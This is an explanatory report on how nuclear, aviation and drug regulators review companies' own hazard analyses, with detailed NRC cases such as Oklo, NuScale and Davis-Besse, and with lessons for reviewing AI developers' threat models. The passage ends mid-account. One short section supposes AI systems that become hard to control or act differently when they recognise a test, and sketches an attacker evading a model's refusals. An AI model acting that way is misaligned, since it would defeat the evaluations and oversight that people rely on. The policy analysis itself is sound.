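# How regulators review companies' own hazard analyses in nuclear power, aviation and drugs, and what this means for AI

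## What is a hazard analysis, and why does the company write it?

Before a company in the United States can run a nuclear reactor, sell a new airliner or market a new drug, it has to persuade a federal agency that the product is safe enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. The company, called the applicant (or, for drugs, the sponsor), writes down what could go wrong and what prevents it, and the agency's reviewers decide whether they believe the account. Companies that build the most capable AI systems now write similar documents, called threat models, which raise the same question of who should check them and how.

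### The parts of a hazard analysis

A hazard analysis is a company's written account of what could go wrong with its product, how likely and how severe that is, and what prevents it. *Risk Assessment*, a set of lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand, reduces the subject to what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Officials who decide on approvals usually want more. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *Hazardous Industry Planning Advisory Paper No 6 Hazard Analysis* (2011), guidance for Australian sites that handle dangerous materials, says the analyst must also judge whether the safeguards are adequate and compare the resulting risk with set criteria.

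A café's electric deep fryer, for example, might have a thermostat that holds the oil at cooking temperature and a separate cut-out that switches off the power if the oil gets far too hot. One line of the maker's analysis might start with the thermostat sticking, which is the initiating event. In the sequence that follows, the oil keeps heating, the cut-out fails too, nobody notices the smoke, and the oil catches fire. The consequence is a burnt cook and a ruined kitchen. The safeguards are the cut-out and the cook, who can pull the plug.

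To estimate how likely a fire is, the company multiplies the chances of each failure that leads to it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the thermostat sticks once in 1,000 days of use, the cut-out fails one time in 100, and the cook misses the smoke one time in ten. A fryer then catches fire once in a million days of use, so 10,000 fryers working 300 days a year have a total of about three fires a year.

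That figure depends on its assumptions. If the thermostat and the cut-out read the same temperature sensor, and thermostats stick because that sensor goes bad, the cut-out won't work when it is needed and there will be 300 fires instead of three. If the cook is usually out front serving customers, there will be 30. For cases like the shared sensor, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on aircraft systems, counts a group of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and it allows no single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable it looks.

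Reactor analyses have the same structure. eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), an optional licensing framework the NRC issued in March 2026, describes an "event sequence" that begins with an initiating event in a plant in a given condition, continues through the successes and failures of equipment and operators, and stops at an end state. The end state need not be an accident, so sequences in which the safeguards work and no radioactive material escapes also belong in the analysis.

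### The same parts in an AI threat model

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm through an AI model, by which steps, and what would stop it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores AI companies' safety policies, quotes one developer's definition of it as a structured process of identifying how "different threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to produce catastrophic outcomes. The developer describes its scenarios by the tasks an actor would give the model, the capabilities they would exploit, or the tools they would use alongside it.

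Suppose the scenario is a biological attack. The initiating event is the decision by a person with some laboratory training to make a pathogen and open an account. In the sequence that follows, the person gets around the model's refusals, uses its answers to complete steps where the attempt would otherwise have failed, obtains the materials and releases the pathogen. The consequence is an outbreak. The company's safeguards are the refusals, filters on questions and answers, and staff who look for suspicious accounts. Much of the analysis depends on the assumptions that the person could not have found equivalent help elsewhere and that the company's tests revealed the model's full capabilities.

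The main difference from the fryer is that the harm may be caused by someone who is trying to get past the safeguards. An attacker blocked by a filter rewords the question and tries again, so a filter that stops 99 attempts in 100 may not stop someone who keeps trying for an afternoon. One good trick may also get past several safeguards at once, as the bad sensor did. The cause may also be the AI system itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists as possible dangers both people who use a model to do harm and future systems that act more independently and become hard to control. Such a system could also make the evidence unreliable if it behaved differently whenever it recognised a test.

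Nuclear and aviation regulators mostly exclude adversaries from the hazard analysis. The FAA's definition of an external event covers gusts, lightning and bird strikes but not sabotage, and its guidance lists separate industry standards for security. The NRC's main licensing rule, eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (1956, much amended since), does not require applicants to design against attack by an enemy of the United States. Applicants for an operating licence must plan for intruders, but they do so in a physical security plan separate from the accident analysis. So the documents in these older industries that look most like an AI developer's hazard analysis leave out adversaries, the part of the problem that AI developers most need to analyse.

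Likelihood is also hard to estimate. In their sketch of what a developer might have to argue, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Nobody has a failure record from which to calculate such a number for an AI model. The New South Wales guidance warns analysts against figures that are "clearly entirely arbitrary". The FAA had a similar problem with emergency evacuations, which have too many contributing factors for it to define suitable scenarios. It therefore exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability analysis and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. A regulator can thus require safeguards even when it can't get a credible number, although this may be harder for AI because the FAA already knows what happens in an evacuation.

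### Why the company writes it

The most obvious reason for the company to write the analysis is that it knows its own equipment. The fryer's designers know why the cut-out sits where it does, and the maker holds the test records. The New South Wales Department of Planning says the quality of an analysis depends on how well the analyst understands the plant and can work out what might go wrong there, and it advises involving the plant's designers and operating staff. It also expects staff to learn about their own hazards by taking part, a benefit the company would lose if a government office wrote the analysis for it.

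The law also requires the company to demonstrate safety. A reactor applicant files a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses its possible accidents. It files a preliminary version for the construction permit and a final one for the operating licence. Under the certification rules in the eCFR, an aircraft manufacturer must show that it meets every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it has shown this, and sign a statement that it has complied. It must also carry out the necessary inspections and tests. The FAA may add its own, and the underlying statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, lets the agency either run tests or require the applicant to run them.

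Buhl and colleagues describe a stronger form of this duty, in which the developer must make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics objected that fixed design rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole, including any hazards the rules had missed.

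Another argument for having the company write the hazard analysis is that the regulator would otherwise have to judge its own work, and after an accident it would have a reason to defend that work.

### The information gap

This arrangement makes the reviewer depend on a company that knows more and gains from approval. Buhl and colleagues expect AI developers to know much more than regulators. Expertise is concentrated in the companies, developers learn about new systems first, and some of their knowledge is tacit, so even a legal duty to share information may not convey it. They see this as a reason to have developers specify adequate safety practices. But they acknowledge that reviewing a safety case takes judgement, so inadequate ones may sometimes pass, and that an agency that relies on industry for information may build up less expertise of its own.

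The company that writes the analysis shares some of the public's interest in safety. A utility whose reactor melts down loses the reactor, and a fryer maker whose products start fires in cafés loses sales. But delay hurts the company immediately and with certainty, while an accident may never happen, or may happen after the people who signed the analysis have moved on. These incentives can weaken the analysis without anyone lying, if the company's engineers stop looking for hazards a little sooner than an outsider would.

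In AI, the company and the regulator may each know things that the other doesn't. The developer in the biological example knows its model, but it has no special knowledge of who wants to make a pathogen or how hard the laboratory work is. The developer quoted in the 2025 assessment allows for this. It sets its thresholds by whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and says the scenario covers an essential part of the path to catastrophe but leaves out many elements outside the model. A government reviewer may well know more than the company about those elements.

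### Four ways to review

A reviewer can check the analysis against acceptance criteria, conditions that the agency has published in advance. NRC staff have a manual for this, the Standard Review Plan, which NRC's *Safety Review* lists among its guidance for reactor applications. One criterion in the licensing rules limits the radiation dose to a person at the edge of the exclusion area, the zone around the reactor that its owner controls. The applicant must show that this person would receive no more than 25 rem in any two hours after an assumed release begins. A limit like that leaves the applicant little room to argue, but a list of criteria covers only what its drafters foresaw.

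The agency can also redo part of the work with its own calculation or test, which is called confirmatory analysis. This is the most direct way to address the author's interest in the result, but it takes skilled staff and time. It can also repeat the author's errors. A reviewer who reruns the fryer calculation with the maker's failure rates will get three fires a year again, even if those rates are wrong.

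Under delegation, the agency lets company employees make approval findings on its behalf and supervises them. The FAA does this, and its systems guidance lists "the Administrator's designees" among its readers, alongside the agency's own engineers. The people doing the checking then know the design, but the applicant pays their salaries.

The agency can also put the evidence before outside experts. The NRC's licensing rules provide for a report from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and the FDA convenes advisory committees on some drugs. Outside experts have less at stake in the decision and may raise questions that neither the company nor the agency thought of, but they depend on the material those two give them.

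All three agencies mix these methods, in different proportions. They also differ in what the company has to show:

| | NRC (reactors) | FAA (aircraft) | FDA (drugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | The applicant, in a safety analysis report | The applicant, in design data, test reports and computations | The sponsor, in a new drug application with its trial data |
| Who reviews | NRC staff, with an outside advisory committee | FAA engineers, and company employees with delegated powers | FDA physicians, statisticians and other scientists, sometimes with an advisory committee |
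| What the company must show | Reasonable assurance that it will follow the rules and not endanger the public | Compliance with every applicable requirement; the FAA must also find no unsafe feature | Safety under the conditions on the label, and substantial evidence that the drug works |
| What the regulator can refuse | A construction permit or operating licence | A type certificate (approval of the design) | Approval to sell the drug |

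"Reasonable assurance" requires an overall judgement, and the NRC can withhold it even if every individual number is acceptable. An aircraft applicant who meets the conditions is "entitled" to the certificate, so an FAA reviewer with a doubt has to tie it to a requirement or an unsafe feature. The FAA can write special conditions for a novel design that the existing rules don't adequately cover. FDA reviewers weigh harm against benefit because almost all effective drugs have side effects. A risk that would rule out approval of a headache pill may be acceptable in a cancer treatment.

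### Three ways an analysis can be wrong

The fryer maker may leave a hazard out. Its engineers might consider overheating but forget that a basket of wet, frozen chips can make hot oil boil over onto the cook's feet. The report would then understate the danger even if every number in it were correct. The New South Wales guidance calls hazard identification the most fundamental part of the process, and later stages rarely repair a gap in it. The US Department of Energy's *Accident Analysis* describes the detailed estimate of consequences as a follow-on to the hazard analysis and "not a fundamentally new examination". A hazard missed in the first stage never enters the calculation, so someone has to ask what is missing, because redoing the arithmetic will not reveal it.

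An analysis can also fail by listing a hazard but making a wrong assumption about it. For example, the maker lists the oil fire but assumes that a cook will be standing by. Aircraft analyses rely on similar assumptions about how fast pilots will recognise a failure and what they will do next. In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times to them, and the FAA revised its systems guidance accordingly in 2024. When a response time is documented, a reviewer can challenge it, for instance by putting ordinary pilots in a simulator, instead of letting it affect the result unchecked.

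Withheld or misreported data are the hardest problem to catch by reading the file. Suppose the maker's tests showed the cut-out sticking in five trials out of 100, but the maker reports only one. Reviewers, outside experts and a confirmatory calculation would all rely on the false figure, so regulators depend on legal duties and on insiders who come forward. The NRC requires information from applicants to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Applicants must also report information with significant implications for safety within two working days, but an applicant breaks this second duty only if it has itself identified the information as significant. The NRC's new framework also bars employment agreements that would stop workers from taking safety concerns to the agency, because an employee who saw the test results may be the only person able to contradict the report.

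## How does the Nuclear Regulatory Commission judge a safety analysis?

NRC staff can start reading a reactor company's safety analysis before the company files it. While the design is still changing, the company can meet with the staff, who learn how the plant works and find out early where the two sides will disagree, for instance over a new method of analyzing accidents. *Acceptance Review Process for Early Site Permit, Design Certification, and Combined License* (2014), an NRC instruction to its own staff, also describes a "readiness assessment", in which reviewers read a draft application and point out what is missing. These steps are voluntary and can save both sides time. Because reviewers are helping to improve a document they will later judge, the NRC keeps the assessment separate from its formal decision to accept the application.

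### From filing to licence

After an application arrives, the staff have 60 days to decide whether to docket it, which means assigning it a number and starting the technical review. They check that it includes every item the regulations require, in enough detail for specialists to review. In the 2014 revision, the NRC raised the standard from enough information to "begin" a review to enough to "conduct" one. Reviewers who start with an incomplete application spend months requesting the missing information. The decision to docket is not a judgment about safety, and a docketed application can still fail for lack of information, as Oklo's did in 2022.

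Specialist branches then review the chapters in their own fields. A reviewer who cannot follow a calculation, or who doubts an assumption, sends the company a formal written question called a request for additional information. The answer joins the record on which the NRC bases its decision. The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), the part of its review manual on accident models, advises reviewers to group their questions by issue so that anyone can later trace a dispute from start to finish.

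Companies don't file every calculation behind a safety analysis report, so the staff also audit supporting files at the company's offices or in an online reading room. If they want to rely on something they find, they ask the company to submit it formally. Audits give reviewers some protection against selective reporting, since they can choose which files to open, but none against a bad test result that the company never wrote up.

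The staff explain what they reviewed, what they concluded and why in a safety evaluation report, which the NRC publishes. For a new reactor, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) also examines the case. Congress created this committee of outside experts in 1957 and capped it at 15 members, and it has worked with nine over the past year, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). Its members question the applicant and the staff, then write a letter to the Commission, the small group of appointees who head the agency. The Commission can ignore the advice, but the letter is public, so people can see when it does.

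In 2014 the NRC planned to take 30 months to review a combined licence, which covers construction and operation together, and 42 months to certify a standard design. Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, now directs it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026).

### The manual

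The NRC wrote the Standard Review Plan in 1975 largely so that an applicant's chances wouldn't depend on which engineer reviewed its safety analysis. An introduction for reviewers of small reactors, part of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* (2014), quotes a 1975 office letter that traced the plan to "the hundreds of conscious choices made by the staff and by the nuclear industry". The companies under review therefore helped shape the criteria, which presumably gave the NRC engineering knowledge it lacked but also led to some compromises. The agency reissued the plan in 1981 with lessons from the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and it had revised the whole plan again by 2007.

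Each section of the plan covers one topic and follows the same outline. In a section on the cut-out in the café's deep fryer, the "areas of review" would be the cut-out, its wiring and its test records. The "acceptance criteria" would name the regulation that applies and a way of meeting it that the staff already accept, such as a cut-out that has its own sensor and trips well below the temperature at which oil ignites. The "review procedures" would give the steps for checking whether the thermostat and the cut-out really use different sensors, perhaps starting with the wiring diagram. "Evaluation findings" would give, in nearly final wording, the conclusion the reviewer must be able to support, and "implementation" would explain how the staff apply the section and to which applications. The ready-made wording makes reviewers commit to a definite conclusion, but a hurried reviewer could simply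 copy it.

The plan is not law, and an applicant may meet the regulations in some other way. But a rule from 1982, now 10 CFR 50.34(h), requires it to compare its plant with the plan and identify every difference in design features, methods of analysis and procedures. For each difference, it must explain how the alternative still satisfies the regulation behind the criterion. The comparison generally uses the edition in force six months before docketing, so the NRC can't change the standard just before a company files. The comparison gives reviewers a list of departures from the plan to examine first, but that list won't include a hazard that the plan itself leaves out.

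The NRC describes the staff's review as "an independent audit of the applicant's analysis". The reviewer checks some parts of the analysis closely and accepts others after a lighter check. Before the review begins, the reviewer and a branch chief decide how closely to examine each part. They may spend less effort on a design identical to one the staff recently approved, and more on an unusual feature or on equipment that has recently had problems at other plants. Managers must approve these choices, and the reviewer must record them in the safety evaluation report, where outsiders can see which parts were checked less closely.

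The NRC also uses risk to decide how deeply to review each part of a plant. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) models the whole plant to estimate how likely each sequence of failures is and which equipment contributes most to the danger. The NRC's own risk specialists identify that equipment early and tell the other reviewers. This is a sensible way to use scarce engineers, but the specialists work largely from the applicant's risk assessment. If the fryer maker's model wrongly treats the thermostat and the cut-out as independent, the cut-out's sensor looks unimportant, and the reviewer may skip the one drawing that would have revealed the error.

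### A burst pipe

The method is most detailed for the loss-of-coolant accident. Most American reactors keep the water around their fuel under such high pressure that it stays liquid at about 600°F. If a main pipe breaks, the water flashes into steam and rushes out. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first with several per cent of the reactor's full power. Emergency systems have to get water back into the core before the fuel overheats. The weak point is the cladding, the thin tube of zirconium alloy that holds the uranium pellets. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, releasing hydrogen and more heat. The reaction also makes the metal brittle, so the tube may shatter when cold water reaches it.

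Under Section 50.46 of the licensing rules, the calculated temperature of the cladding must not exceed 2,200°F at any point, and oxidation must not consume more than 17% of its thickness. The hydrogen produced must not exceed 1% of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must last as long as the fuel needs it. These limits are law, so an applicant that wants to use a different number needs an exemption and can't just explain the difference, as it could for a criterion in the Standard Review Plan.

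The numbers came out of a public dispute. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water escaped through the simulated break instead of reaching the heated core. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, responded with interim criteria that allowed a cladding temperature of 2,300°F. The Union of Concerned Scientists and other critics objected, and hearings ran from January 1972 well into 1973. Under questioning, some of the government's own experts admitted doubts about the computer models behind the criteria. Those doubts had existed inside the government before the hearings, but they got onto the record only because outsiders had a right to ask questions. The final rule lowered the limit to 2,200°F. Its Appendix K also specified how applicants should do the calculation, with deliberately pessimistic assumptions such as 20% more decay heat than the draft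 industry standard of the day.

Chapter 15 of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* covers the events an applicant must analyse, from a turbine trip to a broken pump shaft. Section 15.0 sorts them by how often they are expected to happen. Operators can expect an "anticipated operational occurrence", such as a turbine trip, at least once in the life of a plant. They never expect to see a "postulated accident", such as the break of a large pipe, but the plant must be able to cope with one. The criteria are stricter for the more common events. A turbine trip should leave the fuel undamaged, while a large pipe break may damage some of it as long as the core stays coolable and the radiation dose stays within its limit.

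### Testing the applicant's model

An applicant can't test a main pipe break on a working reactor, so it relies on a computer model. In section 15.0.2 of the plan, the NRC sets out how reviewers decide whether to accept the model. The applicant first describes the accident from beginning to end and ranks the physical processes by how much they affect the result. For a pipe break, heat transfer from the cladding to the steam ranks high, so the program must model it accurately. Processes that have little effect can be modeled more crudely. A qualified engineer must be able to understand the documentation without asking the people who wrote the program.

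The applicant then compares the model with experiments. In a "separate effects" test, engineers isolate one process, for example by pumping water up through a bundle of electrically heated rods and measuring how fast the rods cool. An "integral effects" test uses a scaled-down version of the whole cooling system to check whether the processes interact as the model predicts. Both kinds of test are necessary because a model that predicts each process correctly can still be wrong about their combined effect.

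Small-scale tests can also distort the results. A small test loop has more metal wall for each gallon of water than a real reactor, and the hot walls may boil off water that would have stayed liquid in the full-size plant. The NRC therefore requires the applicant to identify such distortions and work out how much they affect the comparison. In most cases, records from real plants count only as supporting evidence, because the plants' instruments rarely measure enough detail.

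Reviewers also check whether a program gets the right answer for the wrong reasons. Suppose it assumes too little decay heat and also lets too little heat escape from the fuel. The two errors could cancel out in one experiment, giving the correct cladding temperature, but no longer cancel out in a larger break. To catch this, the NRC makes the applicant compare predictions with all the important measurements from a test, not just the temperature that the regulation limits.

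The applicant must run these comparisons with the frozen version of the model that it submitted, and with the same settings that it uses for the plant. It must justify results from any other version case by case, because the NRC warns that even "small" changes can have unintended consequences. Under this rule, an AI developer that tested one version of a model and released a later one would have to justify relying on the earlier results.

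A model that passes all these tests still has some error, and the applicant has to show that the error fits inside the margin. Suppose, with invented figures, that the program predicts a peak of 1,950°F, 250 degrees below the limit. The plant passes if the combined uncertainty is 150 degrees but fails if it is 300, even though the best estimate is the same. Since 1988 the NRC has let applicants choose between a realistic calculation with its uncertainty stated and the pessimistic assumptions of Appendix K, which don't require the same estimate of uncertainty. The realistic calculation usually gives the company more room to operate, but it requires better evidence.

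The NRC staff also have their own computer programs for simulating accidents, mainly TRACE for cooling accidents. They don't rerun every calculation an applicant submits. Checking a result with their own calculation, called a confirmatory analysis, makes most sense when the design or method is new, when the result is close to a limit, or when the applicant's answers haven't settled a doubt. The NRC expects applicants who depart from the Standard Review Plan to provide enough information for the staff to run a confirmatory analysis.

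Such a check is less independent the more the two programs have in common. Some companies' programs, such as Framatome's S-RELAP5, descend from RELAP5, which a government laboratory in Idaho developed for the NRC. TRACE also draws on RELAP5, and developers on both sides have tested their programs against many of the same experiments. A confirmatory run is therefore good at finding a wrong input or a careless assumption about the plant, but less likely to find a physical effect that nobody has measured. The NRC also concedes that some reviews need specialists its technical staff may not include.

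### New designs and old criteria

These precise criteria rest on decades of experience with light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. A molten-salt reactor may have no zirconium cladding, in which case the 2,200°F limit on cladding temperature is no use to a reviewer. The salt may also corrode the vessel, a hazard that a manual for water-cooled plants is unlikely to cover. The duty to list differences under 50.34(h) applies only to light-water plants, so reviewers don't get that list for the designs where they would most want it. The NRC does require applicants to deal with a hazard even when its general design criteria, the basic requirements in the licensing rules, don't cover it, but someone has to notice the gap first.

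The agency first responded by adapting its manual, the Standard Review Plan. In 2010 the Commission told the staff to prepare a review plan for each small reactor design, and the staff began to write design-specific review standards. Each standard has a table showing which sections of the manual apply unchanged, which need small changes, which the staff have replaced and which don't apply. The staff write a standard only if the company holds talks with them before it applies, because they can't adapt the manual to a design they haven't seen. The early standards covered small reactors that used ordinary water, including NuScale's, so they were little help in reviewing molten salt reactors.

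Adapting the manual can also loosen it. In 2005 the NRC wrote that applicants "must" perform separate effects and integral effects tests. In May 2013 it issued a version of the same section for interim use with mPower, a small reactor that Babcock & Wilcox was developing. *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods*, as the mPower version is titled, requires the tests only "if the state of knowledge and existing test data are insufficient". This is reasonable if older experiments cover the new design, and it spares the company very expensive test rigs. It also replaces a fixed requirement with a judgement about whether the old data are good enough, on which the company will have its own view.

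Before adopting Part 53, the optional licensing framework of March 2026, the NRC said it wanted to reduce the number of exemptions that companies request from the older rules. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that risk assessment mostly supplements the analysis under those rules but is central to Part 53. It helps determine which equipment counts as safety equipment and how much emergency planning a site needs. Applicants also propose their own overall measures of risk and targets for them.

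Part 53 lets a company propose what to measure and what target to meet, which suits designs that the old criteria fit badly. A molten-salt company, for example, can explain what failure means for its own plant. But this makes the reviewer's job harder. Under the old criteria, the reviewer of a pipe-break analysis checks whether a calculated temperature is below 2,200°F. Under Part 53, the reviewer must also judge whether the company has chosen the right measure and target, and that judgment depends on a risk model of a reactor that may never have run.

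Test data may become easier to get. In October 2026 the NRC issued a final rule that lets applicants reuse analyses and test results from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects, as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* describes. Critics feared that the agency would stop doing its own checks. The NRC replied that the rule does not let it skip an independent review, but it will have to do these reviews while losing experienced staff.

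### The July 2026 proposal

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to change the older rules as well. The proposal is 553 pages long and combines 17 measures, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that he did not want to "force fit" new technologies into frameworks that no longer suit them, and he called exemptions inefficient and unpredictable.

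For the Standard Review Plan, the most important change may be in how applicants sort accidents. Section 15.0 asks whether an event should happen in a plant's lifetime. Draft guidance that accompanies the proposal would use numerical thresholds instead, which the committee of outside experts describes in the ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026):

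| How often the initiating event happens, per reactor | What the applicant would have to do |
|---|---|
| At least once in 10,000 years | Use the traditional conservative methods, such as those in chapter 15 of the Standard Review Plan |
| Between once in 10,000 and once in a million years | Use realistic assumptions, examine the main uncertainties and show that the remaining safeguards and margins are adequate |
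| Less than once in a million years | Nothing, unless another regulation requires an analysis |

The applicant must use the upper 95% confidence bound of its frequency estimate for each event, which should help with designs that have little operating history. If a company admits that it doesn't know much about how often a new kind of valve fails, its upper bound will be high and the event will get the stricter treatment. But a company that is too sure of itself will report a narrow range, and the event may drop out of the analysis altogether. Reviewers would therefore have to check the frequency estimate as carefully as they now check the accident model, because an event below the last threshold may have no accident model to check.

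The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would also let companies propose alternatives to the acceptance criteria in the regulations, and depart from the general design criteria, without asking for an exemption. For example, applicants must currently analyse what happens if a control rod shoots out of the core or drops from it. Under the proposal, they could suggest a different accident as the test of how well the plant controls its chain reaction. That makes sense for a reactor without control rods, but it also lets the company suggest the accident by which the NRC will judge it. The NRC's staff would therefore need to know the design well enough to think of a worse one.

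The proposal would also loosen control of computer models. A plant owner could make certain changes to its methods of analysis without NRC review if it ran an acceptable programme for checking the models and measuring their uncertainty. The NRC would then review how the company tests its models, and would see fewer of the models themselves.

The ACRS generally supports the proposal but found several problems. The draft guidance treats compliance with the older rules as proof that a plant has adequate defence in depth, meaning enough independent layers of protection. The committee agrees that this holds for large light-water reactors but doubts that it holds for new designs, because the rules reflect how light-water plants have gone wrong. It also found the guidance for choosing sites unclear about sudden surges in the chain reaction, which in some very small reactors could do much more harm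 than a loss of cooling. The committee warned that the rule might contradict itself because it is so broad and the staff wrote it so quickly, and asked them to look for gaps during the comment period.

The rule does not appear to be final yet. Comments closed on 31 August, and the NRC expected to post the final version in December, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). Nieh had said earlier that the Commission might not take it up until early 2027.

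The committee that raised these objections, the ACRS, may soon review less. On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a separate rule that limits the committee to reviews the agency thinks the law requires and to issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December, The Vanguard USA reports. The committee would no longer review the NRC's safety research every three years, and would lose its power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. It would still review new reactors, where its experience is probably most useful. But the Commission could decide whether to ask for other studies, so the committee may be able to send a letter like the one of July 2026 only if the Commission wants it.

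## When has nuclear review stopped a weak analysis, and when has it missed one?

In March 2020 Oklo, a start-up in California, asked the NRC for a licence to build and run Aurora, a very small reactor in Idaho that would generate about 1.5 megawatts of electricity. Sealed tubes called heat pipes, rather than pumped water, would carry heat away from its core. Oklo's was the first combined licence application for an advanced reactor that the NRC accepted for review, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application*. The agency denied it in January 2022 without deciding whether Aurora was safe.

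### Oklo's missing explanation

Oklo had to identify the maximum credible accident, the worst one that could plausibly happen to its Aurora plant, and analyse its effects. It also had to classify the plant's equipment. Equipment needed to control the chain reaction, remove heat or hold in radioactive material normally counts as safety-related and must meet the strictest standards. Oklo used new methods for both tasks and concluded that Aurora needed no safety-related equipment for any of those three functions.

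That may be true of a reactor with so little fuel and heat, but the staff could not work out how Oklo had reached its answer. The denial letter, NRC's *Oklo Inc* (2022), lists their attempts to find out. Normally they would have told the company what was missing and held the application for up to six months. Instead they docketed it in June 2020 and devised a two-step review, with five months to settle four basic topics before scheduling the rest. They held public meetings in August, sent written questions in September and audited Oklo's internal files in October. The answers helped them understand the approach, but they still couldn't define the scope of a full review.

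In December Oklo asked for a pause. The following July it filed two general reports on its methods. The staff found the reports "conceptual in nature", and another engineer could not have used them to repeat the analysis. The staff listed eight gaps and held three meetings to explain them. One gap concerned the conditions for using the accident method. Oklo offered to require an approved quality assurance programme, but the staff replied that this would not be specific enough. Such a programme can check that engineers follow a method without defining the method itself. The staff received the revised reports in October 2021 and found nothing new of substance in them.

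The staff would not review other chapters in the meantime, because the choice of accident and the classification of equipment determine how much of the rest of the application they have to review. The NRC also complained in the letter that Oklo had made little use of its early meetings with the agency. The company had tried out an industry method for choosing accidents, which the NRC later endorsed, but then based its application on a different method.

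The NRC denied the application "without prejudice", so Oklo may apply again. The denial was based on missing information, which Oklo could still supply, and the NRC had found no fault in the reactor. Oklo said it was eager to continue, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Dismisses Application for Oklo Advanced Nuclear Reactor* (2022). Oklo's analysis may have left out a hazard, rested on a bad assumption, or been right. The NRC refused the license because it couldn't check the analysis's conclusion, which is a fairly easy decision before the plant is built.

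### NuScale's boron and steam generators

NuScale, an Oregon company, gave the NRC a much fuller application. At the end of 2016 it asked the agency to certify a small reactor that uses ordinary water and needs no pumps to cool its core. The water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and so restrains the chain reaction. In an accident, valves open and water boils off the core. The steam condenses on the cold containment wall, and the water flows back to the core. The company's analysis showed that the core would stay covered and cool.

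Boron mostly stays behind when water boils, so the returning water contains very little of it and can collect in the space around the core. If a large amount of that water entered the core at once, the chain reaction could restart hours after the emergency systems had worked as designed. The ACRS, the NRC's committee of outside experts, pressed this question in early 2020, when the review was nearly over. NuScale added small holes to the riser, the wide vertical duct above the core, so that water with boron in it would mix with the rest. The NRC accepted this fix for the design itself, but operators might still push diluted water into the core while recovering from an accident. The NRC left the procedures for avoiding that to whichever company applied to build a plant.

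The reviewers made less progress on the steam generators. In most pressurised-water reactors, water from the core runs inside thousands of thin tubes and heats clean water outside them. In NuScale's design, the clean water boils inside long coiled tubes and the core water flows outside them. When water boils in many parallel tubes, the flow can surge back and forth, an effect called density wave oscillation. The surges might wear out the tubes, which separate radioactive water from the steam that leaves the building. NuScale put flow restrictors at the tube inlets to damp the surges, but it did not convince the reviewers that it could predict the surges.

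The NRC staff finished their safety evaluation in August 2020 and left that question open. When the Commission certified the design in 2023, the rule excluded the strength of the tubes under these oscillations, a shielding wall, and a possible leak from a gas-monitoring system. A company that wants to build the plant has to settle all three. This let the NRC approve the parts of the analysis it found convincing without approving the rest.

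By then NuScale was preparing an application for a more powerful version, with each module raised from 50 to 77 megawatts. NRC staff read a draft in autumn 2022 and sent the company their comments in the *Preapplication Readiness Assessment Report* (2022). Its significant issues again included the oscillations and the tube supports. The staff asked for the final design of the flow restrictors and any plans to test whether leaking flow could damage them. On boron, they asked NuScale to discuss how a supplementary system would help keep the reactor shut down long term.

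They also found that NuScale had deleted useful material, which the company called "optimization". The staff warned that the deletions may have removed information they needed to judge safety. One deleted paragraph had given the engineering code for the steam generator's tube supports. The staff acknowledged that the draft was unfinished, and NuScale would have filled some of the gaps anyway. But a reviewer who had seen only the new draft might not have noticed that anything was missing. The NRC approved the uprated design in May 2025. No NuScale module has run yet, so the predictions about its tubes have not been tested at full scale.

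### The hole at Davis-Besse

In the spring of 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in several nozzles, the tubes through which control rods enter the reactor's lid. The cracks ran around the nozzles, so the pressure inside the reactor could have snapped one off and let cooling water escape through the hole. That August the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant shut down to refuel at the end of March. It sent the NRC evidence that the reactor was safe, including its own estimate of the risk.

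The NRC staff had good reason to doubt it. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by GAO, Congress's audit office. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had them too. In mid-September the staff found that the plant failed four of five safety principles. They drafted an order to shut it down, and on 21 November the head of the reactor office forwarded the draft to the Commission.

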